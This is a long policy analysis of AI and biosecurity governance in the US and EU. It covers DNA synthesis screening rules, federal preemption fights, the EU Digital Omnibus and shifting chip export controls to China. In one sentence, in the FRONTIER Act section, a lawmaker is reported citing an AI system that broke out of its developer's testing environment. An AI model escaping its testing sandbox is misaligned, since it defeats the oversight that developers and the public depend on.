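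AI could raise the risk because chatbots may help people without specialist training, and biological design tools may produce harmful sequences unlike the known ones in a company's database. Epstein and colleagues describe an October 2025 experiment in which researchers from Microsoft and other organizations showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools. The same project helped produce a software patch, after which the tools caught all but 3 percent of the malicious orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, consider synthesis the main chokepoint because it turns a digital design into physical material.

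Some biologists regard screening requirements as largely for show, since universities already supervise risky work. Others have long argued that building a pathogen takes practical skill that people can't learn from online information alone, although AI assistance may be weakening that argument. It is also unclear how well voluntary screening worked. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies supplied disguised material related to the 1918 influenza virus. An industry consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at MIT.

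### From Biden's AI order to Trump's biology order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 turned the voluntary screening guidance into a condition of federal research money. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the resulting framework in April 2024. Its announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presented the framework as a way to manage "the risks of AI". Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they screened their orders. The requirement was due to start on April 26, 2025.

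Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The framework for screening synthetic DNA was a separate document and remained in place, but Mehta and Hopkins note that the revocation put the framework's standing in doubt. Two agencies had not finished the technical standards and stress tests that Biden had asked for.

On May 5, 2025, nine days after the screening requirement was due to start, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave the White House science office 90 days to "revise or replace" the screening framework. Trump also asked for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding.

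The 90 days ended in August 2025 with no new policy. Epstein and colleagues, who consider the framework rescinded as of May, found that researchers were confused about which rules applied. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter asking the science office whether it was considering tighter rules and what further authority it needed from Congress.

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. The comparison below draws on Epstein and colleagues; *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, which sets out the two planned stages of Biden's framework; and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

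| | Biden's framework, 2024 | Trump's policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides (DNA letters), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own declaration | Certification, using screening tools that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on who buys them | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified tool has not authorized |
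| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Penalties | No settled way to check compliance | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion from it |

Trump's version is stricter than Biden's on almost every point. Judged by the four levels of durability, the name changed, the legal instrument was replaced and the money is uncertain, but the substance returned in a stronger form. Because of the interruption, a full screening requirement will bind federally funded laboratories about two and a half years after the original start date, and the 50-nucleotide standard will take effect a year later than Biden had planned.

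### Laboratory accidents and attackers

Some evidence suggests that national security framing explains the return of screening. The Department of Health and Human Services' first draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), addressed the threat from "individuals with ill intent" and cited a homeland security directive. Mehta and Hopkins attribute screening's political momentum partly to national security concerns that both parties share.

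Executive Order 14292 focuses less on attackers than on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Many Republicans believe that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing such work. Trump restricted federal money for this research, particularly abroad. He also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace Biden's rules on risky research, which were due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Jay Bhattacharya, who runs the National Institutes of Health, described the follow-up policy of July 2026 in similar terms. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes him saying that some research is "too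 risky to pursue".

Fear of accidents is a safety concern, and Trump put the word "safety" in the order's title a month before his commerce secretary removed it from the name of the US AI institute. Republicans evidently objected to the word only where they associated it with Biden's AI policy. Screening survived by moving from an order about AI to one about biological research, where it addressed a fear that Trump's supporters already had. This change in the perceived threat explains screening's survival better than a security label does. The same change was bad for other biodefense work. In *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise*, NTI welcomed the stronger screening but warned that the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

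Republican interest in screening also predates the new order. Trump's first administration began reviewing the 2010 guidance in 2018, let the work stall and asked for public comments in August 2020. Biden's officials finished the review in 2023. In April 2024, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress urged the White House to make screening mandatory.

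### Companies that want the rule

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required AI developers to report to the government and also contained a provision on screening synthetic DNA. Biden justified both partly by the danger of biological weapons. Trump ended the reporting requirement but ordered officials to strengthen screening.

The most important difference may be who opposed each measure. Large DNA suppliers mostly screen already, at their own expense, and lose business to competitors that don't. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage, which is why major American suppliers have endorsed a mandate. Mehta and Hopkins call such support from industry relatively rare. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter for compulsory screening, according to a co-organizer writing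 in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies had little to lose by signing, since the duty would fall on another industry.

A requirement to test frontier models could gain similar support if the largest developers already tested thoroughly and wanted their rivals to bear the same cost. Mehta and Hopkins warn that incumbents may shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out.

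### What the new policy leaves out

NSTM-6 applies only to recipients of federal funding, and an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives none. A supplier that sells only to private customers can legally continue without screening. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

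Several biosecurity experts gave the policy a qualified welcome in *Science*, according to a summary of the story for Chinese readers, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can obtain or alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, the part of biodefense that Kennedy had withdrawn money from.

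Drew Endy of Stanford worried about NIST, which has little time and no assured funding to write the standards, verify the screening tools and test suppliers. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Without funding, the rule could remain in force with little of the verification that distinguishes it from Biden's version.

### Bills to make screening compulsory

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, against three between 2006 and 2018. They list reports, letters, strategies, executive actions and bills, but no federal statute, so a later president could cancel or weaken the whole system. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to write the rules into law to prevent "policy whiplash", which could discourage suppliers from investing in screening.

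Two Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Ed Markey, proposed mandatory screening standards in 2023 without success. In January 2026 Tom Cotton, a Republican known for hawkish views on China, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require every company selling synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it in the United States to screen orders and check customers. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require this of the private sector. A security framing may have helped win Cotton's support, but the text had changed since 2023, AI had advanced, and other Republicans had already asked for mandatory screening, so the new sponsorship is weak evidence of what framing alone can do.

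The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, which also has bipartisan support. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in that Congress.

A law of this kind would be harder to neglect than the one that created the pandemic office, because it would bind companies directly and many of them want their competitors to obey it. It would still depend on officials to write the details. NTI proposes giving the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules, but officials missed the deadline Congress set for the cyberattack reporting rule.

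## Competitiveness and innovation as the alternative framing

Politicians disagree about which AI harms are serious, but almost all want economic growth. Advocates of AI governance who doubt the security strategy could therefore present their measures as ways to support innovation. A new government of either party might prefer to keep such measures and take credit for the results.

Several writers have extended this argument to safety measures. Shortly before Trump returned to office, Brundage warned in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* that competition was leading AI companies to cut corners. Looking for remedies that Trump could also defend as good for American industry, he suggested more AI experts in government, prizes for safety research, and a federal safety law that would replace conflicting state laws and clarify when companies are liable for harm. The Stimson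 Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) argues that safeguards help the country compete because people will adopt American AI widely only if they trust it. The law scholar Kevin Frazier supports rapid adoption of AI, but he also wants the government to become much better at testing models, and he calls this kind of preparation "what progress actually requires" in *The End of the AI Binary* (2026).

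Critics suspect that the competitiveness framing protects only measures that impose no duties on companies, such as subsidies, technical standards and research bodies, and that it gives opponents a ready argument against measures that do.

### Trump's 2019 order and the 2020 act

In February 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told agencies to favor AI in their research budgets and to open government data and computing resources to researchers. He also asked NIST for a plan on technical standards and had the White House budget office advise agencies on how to regulate AI without needlessly slowing it. Biden left the order in force throughout his term, and the Stimson Center describes his 2023 order as building on Trump's first-term initiatives.

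The 2019 order therefore outlasted both of Biden's main AI documents. But Biden had little to gain by revoking Trump's order, which imposed no duties on companies. Agencies had also neglected much of the work it required. In 2022 Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University checked the requirements in this order, a second Trump order on AI and a 2020 statute, and could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 percent of them.

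The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had a firmer legal basis. It set up an office to coordinate federal AI research, authorized a network of research institutes, and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in 2023. Trump kept the act's definition of AI when he ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in 2026.

Congress passed the act as part of the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the bill over unrelated disputes about social media and the names of military bases, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. The act, which dealt with research and competitiveness, became law because it was attached to a security bill that Congress was determined to pass.

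Research funding has been less secure than the statute. In July 2025 the National Science Foundation announced $100 million for five AI research institutes while Trump was asking Congress to cut its total budget by more than half. Kasdin found that science programs tend to be short-lived, which is a reason to doubt that a growth rationale is enough to protect them.

### Chip subsidies in return for shares

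The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and expand semiconductor factories in the United States, along with a 25 percent tax credit. Biden signed it after 17 Republican senators had voted for it. In March 2025 Trump called it a "horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it.

Congress did not repeal the CHIPS Act. Biden's officials had already signed contracts for most of the money, and companies were building factories in Republican states such as Texas and Ohio. Such investments are one of the protections Patashnik describes. In July 2025 Trump signed a budget law that raised the act's tax credit to 35 percent.

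Trump then changed what the government received for its money. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9 percent stake in return for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest came from a program to make secure chips for the military. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants or share in Intel's profits from the subsidized projects.

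On the four levels of durability, the act kept its name, legal force and most of its money, but its substance changed from grants to part ownership. The conditions on Intel were easier to remove than the subsidy. The act is an imperfect test of competitiveness framing because its backers also presented it as protection against dependence on Asian factories, and it barred recipients from expanding advanced chipmaking in China.

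### The AI Action Plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 actions for federal agencies. Frazier describes it as generally favoring light regulation. Agencies were to look for rules that held back AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal funding. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework that the 2020 act had required.

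The plan also supported some work that safety advocates wanted. It called for research on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control, and it gave the US institute a role in testing frontier models for national security risks. The government would pay for the research and test models with companies' consent. The plan did not propose requiring developers by law to test their models before release.

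Even the plan's uncontroversial items depended on later effort. One was a center where companies and the government could share information about AI-related cyber threats. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how much progress the cybersecurity agency has made in setting it up.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

States have written most of the American laws that specifically regulate AI companies. Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could therefore remove many duties at once. Its supporters say that companies cannot innovate under 50 different sets of rules, and that the resulting delay would help China.

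In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. LawAI, a legal research group, says this moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Governors and state lawmakers of both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter version and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The final law also raised the tax credit for chip factories, so Congress accepted competitiveness as a reason for a larger subsidy but not for suspending state laws.

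Republican leaders next considered adding an override to the annual defense bill. They dropped the idea in December 2025, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The 2020 act had become law as part of an earlier defense bill, but an override was too contentious to include.

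Acting alone, Trump then ordered the Justice Department on December 11, 2025 to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had such laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges, and the next president could disband it.

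In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that for three years the act would override state laws on developing AI, but not those on using or deploying it. In exchange, the largest developers would face new federal duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the override could reach three existing state laws on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. LawAI also opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

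Senators Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill that would go further. It would make developers of the most advanced models design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would also override state AI laws and that the main dispute was over who would test the models. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill by late September.

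In little more than a year, supporters of an override went from offering almost nothing in return to discussing a federal power to block models. The appeal to innovation had not won them enough votes.

The November 2026 elections weakened their position further. Rijo (2026) concluded in *Democrats win Congress* that the results had upended Republican plans for an override. Democrats intend to propose independent tests of advanced models and clearer liability for AI companies (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026), but Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules. WilmerHale counts 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat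 as a chance to pass light rules that do not sacrifice innovation.

The elections also suggest that growth is not always popular. WilmerHale notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on fears about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and higher electricity bills, which many voters blame on data centers. Supporters of a measure that helps companies build more data centers may now need a better argument than competitiveness.

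### Europe postpones its strictest AI rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Supporters said the amendments would simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness.

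The European Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). They have been in force since July 27, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) sets out what changed:

- Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.
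- Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products will start on August 2, 2028.
- Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but the law no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.
- The EU's AI Office gains wider powers to supervise companies, including inspections and fines.
- A new ban covers AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

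Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act too demanding, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. She is right that most of the high-risk requirements remain in the law. But the delay could permanently exempt some products. A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software changes often, so many companies will probably lose this exemption within a few years.

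Europe weakened these duties without a change of leader, since Ursula von der Leyen headed the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed the delay. The amendments are therefore little evidence of whether such duties would survive a new government. They do show that a duty is vulnerable before it takes effect, even when it is set by statute.

Besides competitiveness, another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the EU's national governments insisted on fixed dates, which make another delay harder because lawmakers would have to amend the act again. Parliament also rejected the Commission's proposal to drop companies' duty to train staff.

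### Duties that companies might accept

Competitiveness framing does not put every duty at risk. European lawmakers added the ban on sexual deepfakes to a law meant to reduce burdens, probably because the harm was obvious and few respectable companies made money from it. The AI Office's new powers are a more useful precedent for AI governance. Supporters can defend them as simplification, since a company that builds both a model and the product based on it will often deal with one regulator instead of several national ones.

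American lawmakers have offered companies a similar bargain. In July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents while creating a single national standard for managing catastrophic risk. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan said the act would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Scott Franklin, a Republican, stressed that it would not apply to startups, because it covers only companies that spend heavily on AI research.

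The sponsors combined competitiveness with other arguments. Erin Houchin, another Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said innovation and guardrails were both needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries". If the bill passes, it will be hard to tell which framing won the votes.

State bills offer better evidence because some have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. A duty that requires little change from companies may survive under any of the three framings.

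The argument from trust is weaker than its advocates suggest. The European Commission's *AI Act* presents the law as a way to build trust and increase investment in AI, yet lawmakers postponed its most expensive duties, citing competitiveness. A company pays for compliance immediately, but the benefits of public trust come later and also go to its competitors. The argument is also weaker if people adopt AI quickly even when it hasn't been tested.

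Frazier wants Congress to pass testing rules because executive actions may not last, but he also wants those rules to include expiry dates and regular reviews so that they keep up with the technology. The lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity law show the danger of expiry dates. Congress could instead require regular updates to the tests while leaving the duty to test in force.

### What each framing can support

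| Kind of measure | Competitiveness framing | National security framing |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Chip subsidies survived, partly in return for shares | Biodefense funding continued, but the cybersecurity agency shrank |
| Voluntary standards | NIST's AI risk framework survived, with changes planned | NIST's cybersecurity framework survived three changes of party |
| Mandatory tests or checks | Europe delayed its high-risk duties; Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act | DNA screening returned in a stricter form; AI companies' reporting duty ended |
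| Liability | Mostly a reason for clear, uniform rules | The 2015 cybersecurity law protects companies from some lawsuits |

Security and competitiveness framings have both protected voluntary standards well, and both have sustained funding without securing the work it was meant to support. Security framing offers a better argument for mandatory tests. Companies have little reason to consider the full harm to others from an attack using their models when deciding how much to test, so the government can justify requiring more. A competitiveness framing would naturally leave testing at the level customers will pay for. However, it gives companies a reason to accept a requirement that replaces many conflicting ones, which a security rationale alone does not.

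Neither the competitiveness framing nor the national security framing does much to support making companies pay for harm. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Brundage argues that clearer liability would give businesses certainty and make them bear more of the costs of the risks they create, but a law could also provide certainty by protecting companies from lawsuits. The case for compensating injured people fits most naturally within a safety framing. Trahan plans to introduce a bill confirming that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems cause harm, and she will have to persuade Republicans that this is worth the cost to the industry.

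## Export controls on AI chips

If national security framing makes AI policy durable, the American controls on selling AI chips to China should be the most durable. They target a named rival, rest on a statute, and have support from both parties. The licensing system has lasted, but since April 2025 the Trump administration has blocked sales of one chip, allowed them again, and then allowed sales of a far more powerful chip in return for a share of the proceeds.

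### What the controls restrict

An export control requires a company to get a government license before sending certain goods abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill, lets the Commerce Department decide which goods need a license. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that can buy American technology only under a license. Unlike the 2015 cybersecurity law, the act has no expiry date.

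The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reviews export license applications. It applies a "presumption of denial" to some goods, refusing almost all applications, and decides on others case by case.

Officials measure AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Officials also look at memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which matters especially for running a finished model.

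The 2018 act gives the controls a permanent legal basis but also makes them easy to change. It exempts them from the public comment that agency rules usually need. A new export rule can take effect on the day it is published, so a president can reverse an existing rule almost as easily as an executive order.

### From Obama to Biden

Controls on chip exports to China have continued through three changes of party in the White House. In 2015 Barack Obama's Commerce Department stopped Intel from selling processors to Chinese supercomputing centers that it linked to nuclear weapons research. Donald Trump kept that restriction and in 2019 added the Chinese technology company Huawei to the Entity List. His officials also pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. David Feith, a former official in Trump's State Department and National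 Security Council, calls the lithography restriction the clearest success of export controls (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

Joe Biden kept Trump's controls and, on October 7, 2022, extended them from particular buyers to China as a whole. Exporters needed a license for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400 but high memory bandwidth. In December 2024 the department restricted sales of advanced memory too.

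Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained the aim in September 2022. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in such technology, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

### The diffusion rule

A week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. The other roughly 120 countries were each limited to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The H100 is an earlier Nvidia chip with the same TPP as the H200.

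Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Nvidia and several friendly governments had objected to the limits, and Trump was starting a tour of Gulf states that wanted large numbers of chips.

The Biden administration issued both the 2022 controls and the diffusion rule under the same statute and with a security rationale. Trump kept most of the 2022 controls but dropped the diffusion rule, so neither framing nor legal form can explain the difference. The diffusion rule restricted sales even to friendly countries, which gave it more opponents, and it had not yet taken effect when Trump dropped it.

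Dropping the new rule also weakened the older controls, because Biden's officials had made the existing restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries part of it. According to Feith, when enforcement stopped without a replacement, subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200. The bureau did not state publicly that these sales needed a license until May 31, 2026, more than a year later.

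### The H20 and H200 deals

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. This arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging fees for license applications.

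Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that he called the payment a tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that officials planned to collect it as an import duty when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. Under the new export rules, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out.

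The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the other terms, in force since January 15, 2026:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Americans had received 400,000 H200s, Chinese buyers could have up to 200,000.
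- The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China when Biden left office | Sales to China in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | No license needed | License needed, case-by-case review |
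| H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The sales were slow to begin. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 days after Trump's December announcement. Feith testified that none had arrived by April. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

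Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products to China in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the 25 percent duty applied to all of them, the government earned about $600 million. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, though the government had issued new export restrictions the day before. The January rule still allows applications, so sales could resume without a policy change.

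### What lasted and what Trump gave up

The 2018 act, the licensing system and the bureau that runs it are all intact. The principle that China should not get the best American chips also survives, but in a weaker form. Biden set an absolute limit, and the H200 exceeds it more than threefold. Trump holds back only the leading generation, so a chip can become acceptable simply because Nvidia has made a better one. This is close to the older approach that Sullivan said the United States had abandoned.

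The concessions went beyond particular chips and the diffusion rule's country tiers. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued an Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed company. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that additions to the Entity List were on course for their lowest annual total in a decade.

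Shaw's forecast that Trump would keep or expand policies aimed at China was therefore only half right for chips. Most of the changes happened within a single presidency, so a study of whether a policy survives the next change of party would miss the reversals between April and December 2025.

### Two security arguments for opposite policies

Supporters of denying China chips argue that computing power is its scarcest resource for AI. Feith cites estimates that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States, and that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).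 Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting these sales because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in allowing them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the restrictions give Huawei a protected home market and that licensed sales preserve American influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the case more bluntly in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". His bureau exempted the January rule, which loosened the controls, from Trump's general limits on new regulation, on the grounds that the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security".

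China's past behavior counts against the dependence argument. Feith notes that Beijing sought self-reliance in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. Chinese buyers also have good reason not to depend on a supplier whose government has changed its policy so often. The cap on shipments further weakens the argument, because a volume small enough to protect the American lead may be too small to discourage anyone from buying Huawei's chips.

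Many chips have reached China despite the policy of denial. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 was about a third of China's total computing power, which implies that smuggling increased what China would otherwise have had by about half. Feith sees the effort spent on smuggling as a sign that the controls hurt, and Chinese companies do complain openly of shortages. For the next few years, the case for denial looks stronger. Its long-term effect on Huawei is harder to judge, because a captive market gives the company both the money and a reason to improve.

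Security framing cannot settle this dispute because both sides accept it. They agree that China is the problem but disagree about whether selling it chips makes the problem worse. Trump could therefore switch policies while still citing national security, without admitting that he had put business first.

### Controls the president can trade

The framing also made the controls something the United States could trade for concessions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Lutnick linked their removal to Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets. Trump's H200 decision came less than six weeks after he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. He did not have to consult Congress, because the 2018 act leaves licensing to the executive branch.

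A measure aimed at a foreign rival can be bargained away in talks with that rival, a risk that most domestic safety rules don't face. China will offer a lot for advanced chips or for an end to restrictions on its companies, but it would offer nothing for the repeal of an American rule on biased hiring software. The wide presidential discretion that makes security powers useful in a crisis also makes this bargaining easy. Senate Democrats understood the risk and publicly pressed Trump over the chip controls when he met Xi again in September 2026, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes.

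### Congress tries to fix the limits in law

Members of both parties have tried to limit this discretion. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in the defense bill it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025. Huang lobbied against such a provision when he met members of the Senate banking committee that December (The National, 2025). Warren, whom he did not meet, accused him of lobbying Republicans "in secret" (Brown, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). The White House supported Nvidia's effort to remove the measure, and Congress dropped it from the final bill.

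New bills attracted even larger majorities. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would control renting advanced chips over the internet, and its foreign affairs committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2. Most members of each party supported both. Senator Banks got a version of AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

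Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and he gave it on December 3, 2026, shortly before his committee questioned Huang in public. Huang had declined to testify in June and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. At the hearing, he told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Scott said of the two parties, "We are of one mind when it comes to US national security." Warren also blamed the administration, asking "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

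The hearing also showed how close the company was to the officials who license its exports. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports Huang's disclosure that Trump had phoned him twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive in November. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refused to appear on December 17.

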